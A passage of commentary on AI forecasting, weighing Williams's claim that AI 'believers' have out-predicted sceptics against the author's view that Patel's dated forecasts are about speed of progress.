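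Williams also thinks the believers have forecast AI progress better than many of their critics. In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did. Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario for the years up to 2026 has held up surprisingly well. Williams concludes that sceptics have to allow that they may be wrong, and that this possibility should "weigh heavily on collective decision making".

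That seems right as advice for governments, which have to prepare for outcomes they consider unlikely. But it is a weak defence of Patel's forecast, because nearly everyone in this debate expects AI to keep improving, including sceptics such as Naam and Lambert. Patel's two dated claims are about speed, which is what Williams doubts. If AI first matched the best experts in every field in 2060, Patel's forecast would be off by 30 years, even though he was right that AI would keep improving.
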